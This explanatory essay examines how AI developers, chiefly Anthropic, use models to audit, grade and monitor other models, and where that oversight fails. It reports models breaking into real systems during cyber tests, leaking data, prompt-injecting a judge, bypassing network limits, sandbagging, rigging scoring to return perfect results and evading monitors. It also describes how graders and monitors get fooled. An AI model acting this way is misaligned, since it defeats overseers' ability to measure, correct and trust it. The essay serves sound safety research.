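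The auditor can strongly influence what it finds. In one conversation, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 controlled a city's water supply during a drought and discovered that luxury hotels were getting over 200 times as much water per person as the slums. The auditor mentioned in its reasoning that the model might alert the public. It then added a line to a tool's output saying that a file of press contacts had been found, and GPT-4.1 emailed the reporters listed in it. Bowman and colleagues call the added line "somewhat gratuitous". The conversation shows that GPT-4.1 would leak information under those conditions, but not how often it would do so without a hint.

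A flawed auditor can also miss misbehavior by never creating the situation that would prompt it. A deceptive auditor could do this on purpose, or hint to the model that the conversation is a test. People can find the hints by reading the saved conversations, but those contain no record of situations the auditor never created. To look for such gaps, developers can train a model to have a known fault and see whether the auditor finds it. They can also have people, or another company's models, write some of the situations.

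Safety tests can also have gaps when their designers are honest. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic admits that its audits before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise with no intended solution and mixed signs of whether the setting was real, but has since added one. In this exercise, Claude Mythos 5, the model in the worst incident, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real settings.

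Automated audits also have trouble reproducing long runs. The runs that led to the break-ins lasted about 10 to 34 hours each. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, Anthropic acknowledged that the automated auditor has difficulty faking very long records convincingly. The company had introduced a 24-hour round of tests before its own staff could use the model as an agent, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, while Anthropic was monitoring staff use of the model.

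### Grading the transcripts

A model might grade other models from its own family too leniently. Anthropic tested this by giving several Claude models a set of transcripts in which a weaker model sometimes did something unacceptable, such as raising its own access permissions or misleading the user. It told the graders either that Claude had produced a transcript or that another leading model had, and compared their safety scores.

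| Grader | Favouritism towards transcripts labelled as Claude's |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Measurable, especially when the instructions reminded it that it was Claude |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Noticeable in three of the four versions of the test |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale |
| An earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview | Less than 0.1 points, which could be chance |

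The larger models' results are reassuring about loyalty to a name, but the test varied only the name. Anthropic deliberately used transcripts from a model that was not among the graders, so that no grader could recognise its own work. The test therefore does not show whether a grader would be lenient towards reasoning that resembled its own, as Goel and colleagues found that model judges tend to be. Even an impartial grader can miss the same fault in every model's transcripts.

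The text being graded can mislead an honest grader. While an early version of Mythos Preview was working on a coding task, a judging model rejected its work several times, partly because of a software error. Mythos Preview then tried to slip instructions for the judge into its submission, and in its reasoning it correctly called this a prompt injection. Anthropic counted fewer than ten such cases and thinks the attempt would have fooled very few models.

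Anthropic found a more serious failure when it checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the break-ins. The monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true and judged that nobody was being harmed. The same monitors caught the other incidents, and Anthropic reports that its new live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably catch this behaviour. In experiments at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, models whose rewards came from a weak judge learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so a monitor's weaknesses could matter more if developers train models against its verdicts.

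Human spot checks are the usual safeguard against a bad grader. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade 1,000 transcripts to find out whether Mythos Preview had held back in tests of dangerous abilities. A researcher then read the 20 that received suspicious scores. In one, Mythos Preview had found the correct answers to a task through access it was not expected to use, then chosen a less accurate but still unfair submission because a perfect one would look suspicious. The researcher also found false alarms, including one that occurred because the grader saw only part of a long transcript.

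Reading the flagged transcripts can reveal false alarms but not misses. To estimate the misses, people have to read some of the transcripts that the grader passed. For example, if they read 100 randomly chosen transcripts from the remaining 980 and found nothing wrong, they could be about 95% confident that the grader had missed fewer than 3% of the 980, or about 29 transcripts. That would rule out a common fault, but a rare one could still go undetected.

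### Searching the records

Developers also use models to search more records than people could read. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts of its behaviour. Tools based on Claude Opus 4.6 summarised them in stages and rated every summary for surprising or worrying behaviour. Researchers then read some of the summaries and the transcripts behind them. This review revealed that the model had occasionally got round network restrictions to download data that let it cut corners on its task. It succeeded in about 0.01% of training episodes.

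A search can fail unnoticed because a reader who sees only the summaries can't tell what they leave out. In July 2026, Anthropic announced three incidents after searching for break-ins in roughly 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which it thought a model might have reached the internet. It relied on AI agents for the search because it wanted to report quickly. The agents missed a set of transcripts in which models had also been online. One of those transcripts recorded a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found the set in August while collecting files for METR.

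An ordinary oversight is enough to explain the miss. But Anthropic would have seen the same clean result if the agents had deliberately hidden the set, so it could not tell from the result which had happened. It discovered the gap by reaching the same records through a different route, which it took only because an outside organisation had asked to see them.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for concrete signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Finding all four is some evidence that the search works, but a search with a 70% chance of catching each incident would still catch all four 24% of the time. Developers could better estimate the share of incidents the search catches by planting a few hundred invented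 ones in the records and counting how many it finds, provided the invented ones are as hard to spot as real ones.

### Taking the model's word for what it believed

In July, Anthropic said, based on the models' written reasoning, that they appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that the reasoning had been biased in favour of continuing the task, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said. Anthropic had accepted the account that the models under investigation gave of their own motives, which is the mistake philosophers warn about in discussions of self-vouching.

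The investigators then looked for evidence that did not depend on that account. They edited the record to make it clearer that the setting was real, then restarted Mythos 5 from various points in it. Mythos 5 became more likely to mention possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the output of each tool without the rest of the record. The copies were much more likely to see signs of a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the attack.

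In this experiment, copies of the suspect model provided useful evidence against it. The copies had no task to finish, so they had less reason to explain the signs away. Direct questions worked less well. Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers, and it admitted possible harm more readily when the investigators told it that no outside observer would see what it wrote.

### Repairing the test software

A model that repairs the software used to test it could affect every result at once. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that staff under time pressure had used the model extensively to debug the infrastructure for evaluating it, analyse results and fix problems. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such access to influence the system that measures it.

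Such a distortion can be accidental. Suppose a test program crashes whenever the tested model tries a forbidden command. A model asked to stop the crashes might make the program skip those runs, and the score would improve because the worst behaviour no longer counted. A deceptive model could make the same change on purpose and truthfully describe it as a fix for the crashes. Models have already tampered with scoring in other settings. In two of the 20 transcripts the researcher read in the check for holding back, Mythos Preview had altered the scoring system so that it always returned a perfect score.

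Anthropic gave two reasons for thinking that Opus 4.6 did not pose a significant risk. It believed that its current training methods were unlikely to produce models with dangerous and coherent misaligned goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is partly circular, since a model that had tampered with the tests would also have left no evidence in their results. However, some of the evidence came from staff who had used the model in their own work, from outside testers, and from measurements of the model's network. The first reason depends on experience with earlier models, so it becomes weaker as new models differ more from them.

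Several ordinary precautions would reveal most tampering. Engineers can run the repaired software on an older model whose scores they already know, and on a model trained to misbehave, to confirm that the misbehaving model still fails. They can have another company's model examine every change, much as David Wheeler used a second compiler to check the first. They can also read the changes themselves, though this is the precaution they are most likely to neglect when rushed. Anthropic warned in the same card that teams under pressure may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

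Mowshowitz thinks the problem goes well beyond one model's repairs. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, he complained that most of the card consists of Claude evaluating Claude, with little or no human supervision even when people had noticed something odd. He also objected that new models appear every month or two and that outside testers get only days with each.

### Several tests and one family of readers

Developers use models as assessors mainly because there are too many transcripts for people to read. At ten minutes each, one person would need about 28 working years to read 300,000 transcripts, and about 850 to read the 9.2 million that Claude reviewed after the break-ins. People could read a small random sample instead, but they would probably miss behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 episodes. A model can read every transcript, so it can find some of these rare cases even though it makes mistakes.

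Anthropic also argues that it does not depend on any one test. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview combines an alignment audit, experience using the model internally, monitoring of the model's training, the record of earlier models, and tests of how well the model can act covertly. The update separately assesses whether security and monitoring would stop any harmful actions the model attempted. The company says its sources of evidence are often independent, and concludes that the overall risk is very low but higher than for earlier models.

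That conclusion depends on how independent the sources are. A training record and a simulated conversation are different kinds of evidence, but a Claude model summarised the first and scored the second. Claude models also looked for signs of holding back and acted as the monitor in the tests of covert action. Critics of the system cards object that when models from one family agree that another model in that family is safe, their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions. In the Mythos 5 incident, for example, a Claude model argued that its targets were simulated, and a Claude-based monitor accepted the argument. Using another company's models would help only partly, because their errors overlap with Claude's too.

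Some of Anthropic's evidence avoids this difficulty. Activation measurements during Mythos Preview's training showed that, in a small number of episodes, the model was considering how a grader would score its work without mentioning this in its written reasoning. In one case it was considering how to keep certain actions from being noticed. A grader from any model family could not have learned this from the transcript.

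Using older or weaker models as graders is meant to reduce the risk of deception. Anthropic believes that Opus 4.6 and its predecessors could not have reliably hidden coherent misaligned goals during such heavy use, so any such goals would have produced warning signs. If that is right, Opus 4.6 is a safer judge of Mythos Preview than Mythos Preview would be of itself. The arrangement is a short version of bootstrapping oversight.

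The drawback of an older grader is that it misses more. In one test, Anthropic told models to carry out a harmful side task without alerting a monitor based on Opus 4.6. Under realistic conditions, Mythos Preview succeeded unnoticed in about 4% to 5% of attempts, compared with 0% to 3% for Opus 4.6 and less than 1% for Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview did better mainly because its written reasoning did not mention the side task. Anthropic takes these low rates as evidence that its monitoring would probably catch complex covert work, but acknowledges that it cannot fully rule out that the model held back on this test.

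Developers sometimes use a more capable model as the grader. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic used the more capable Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 to question the new model and score it in about 2,600 test sessions. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview comment on its alignment report for Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview wrote that the evaluation had been done under time pressure and had left some questions unexplained. This criticism is more credible than approval would have been, because a model inclined to favour related models would be less likely to offer it.

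The Singapore Consensus says that nobody has verified the alignment of the AI systems that oversee others. It calls this a core research gap, and says that developers' growing use of AI in their own research makes the problem worse. It also warns that the people in charge may struggle to understand the oversight system. Anthropic has also reported finding errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security while developing Mythos Preview. It does not think the errors created a significant risk with that model, but says that the same standard would not be good enough for more capable ones.

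### Checks from outside the company

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models and published the results on the same day. Anthropic ran its audit on four OpenAI models and two of its own. Bowman and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as Anthropic's models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with harmful requests. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy.

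Claude models still invented the situations, played the user and scored the conversations, although the grader did not know which model it was scoring unless the model identified itself. The result favoured a competitor, which is some evidence against bias towards Claude, but it does not show that the grader noticed everything. Bowman and colleagues say that automatic scores for long, unusual conversations are not completely reliable, and that the absolute scores mean little because they depend on which problems the auditor looked for. They also could not run tests that require a model's private reasoning, because neither company shared it. Both companies could learn more if each company's graders scored the same conversations and people read the ones on which the graders disagreed.

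Reviews by METR provide evidence that does not come entirely from the developer. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. Anthropic claimed, among other things, that testing had found no dangerous and coherent misaligned goals, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. The first claim is much more reassuring if the second is true. METR used Anthropic's report and system card, along with outside research, its own measurement of how long a task the model could complete, and early results from tests METR had not released. Measurements like these can help reviewers judge, without relying on Claude as the grader, what the model can hide.

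METR's agreement to investigate the four break-ins goes further by giving METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and letting Anthropic's employees share confidential information with METR's investigators. METR can then look for incidents that Anthropic's searches missed, instead of only checking the ones they found. The first stage lasts eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it. Anthropic has also set conditions that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards, and it plans to publish more regularly what it learns about its models' behaviour.

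Outside testers face some of the same obstacles as the developer. When Apollo Research tested Opus 4.6, the model's responses often included a suspicion that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that this happened too often for its results to provide reliable evidence about the model's alignment. More time and better access might have helped, but an outside organisation has no special way to make a test look like real use.

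In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators from outside organisations. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could choose which unflagged transcripts to read, inspect changes to the test software as engineers make them, and object before a decision is final. The documented failures occurred at these points. But an evaluator who relied on the company's own models to summarise its records would inherit the models' mistakes. Wildeford responded to the Opus 4.6 card by demanding independent evaluators with real authority, and an evaluator who can delay a release has far more authority than one who can only write a report.

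OpenAI has proposed requiring safety cases for training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Developers would have to explain why their tests would have found a problem, not just report that they found none. Anthropic's 2025 assessment of Claude 4 was not meant as a safety case, but one of its authors suggested informally that a future one might let neutral experts read tens of thousands of pages of internal examples and say whether they agreed with the company's conclusions.

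With no finished model to test, a safety case written before a training run would have to rely on results from earlier models and on the safeguards around the training, such as the network restrictions that Mythos Preview got round. To judge the case, reviewers would need to know which of those results depended on work done by a model, and how people had checked that work.
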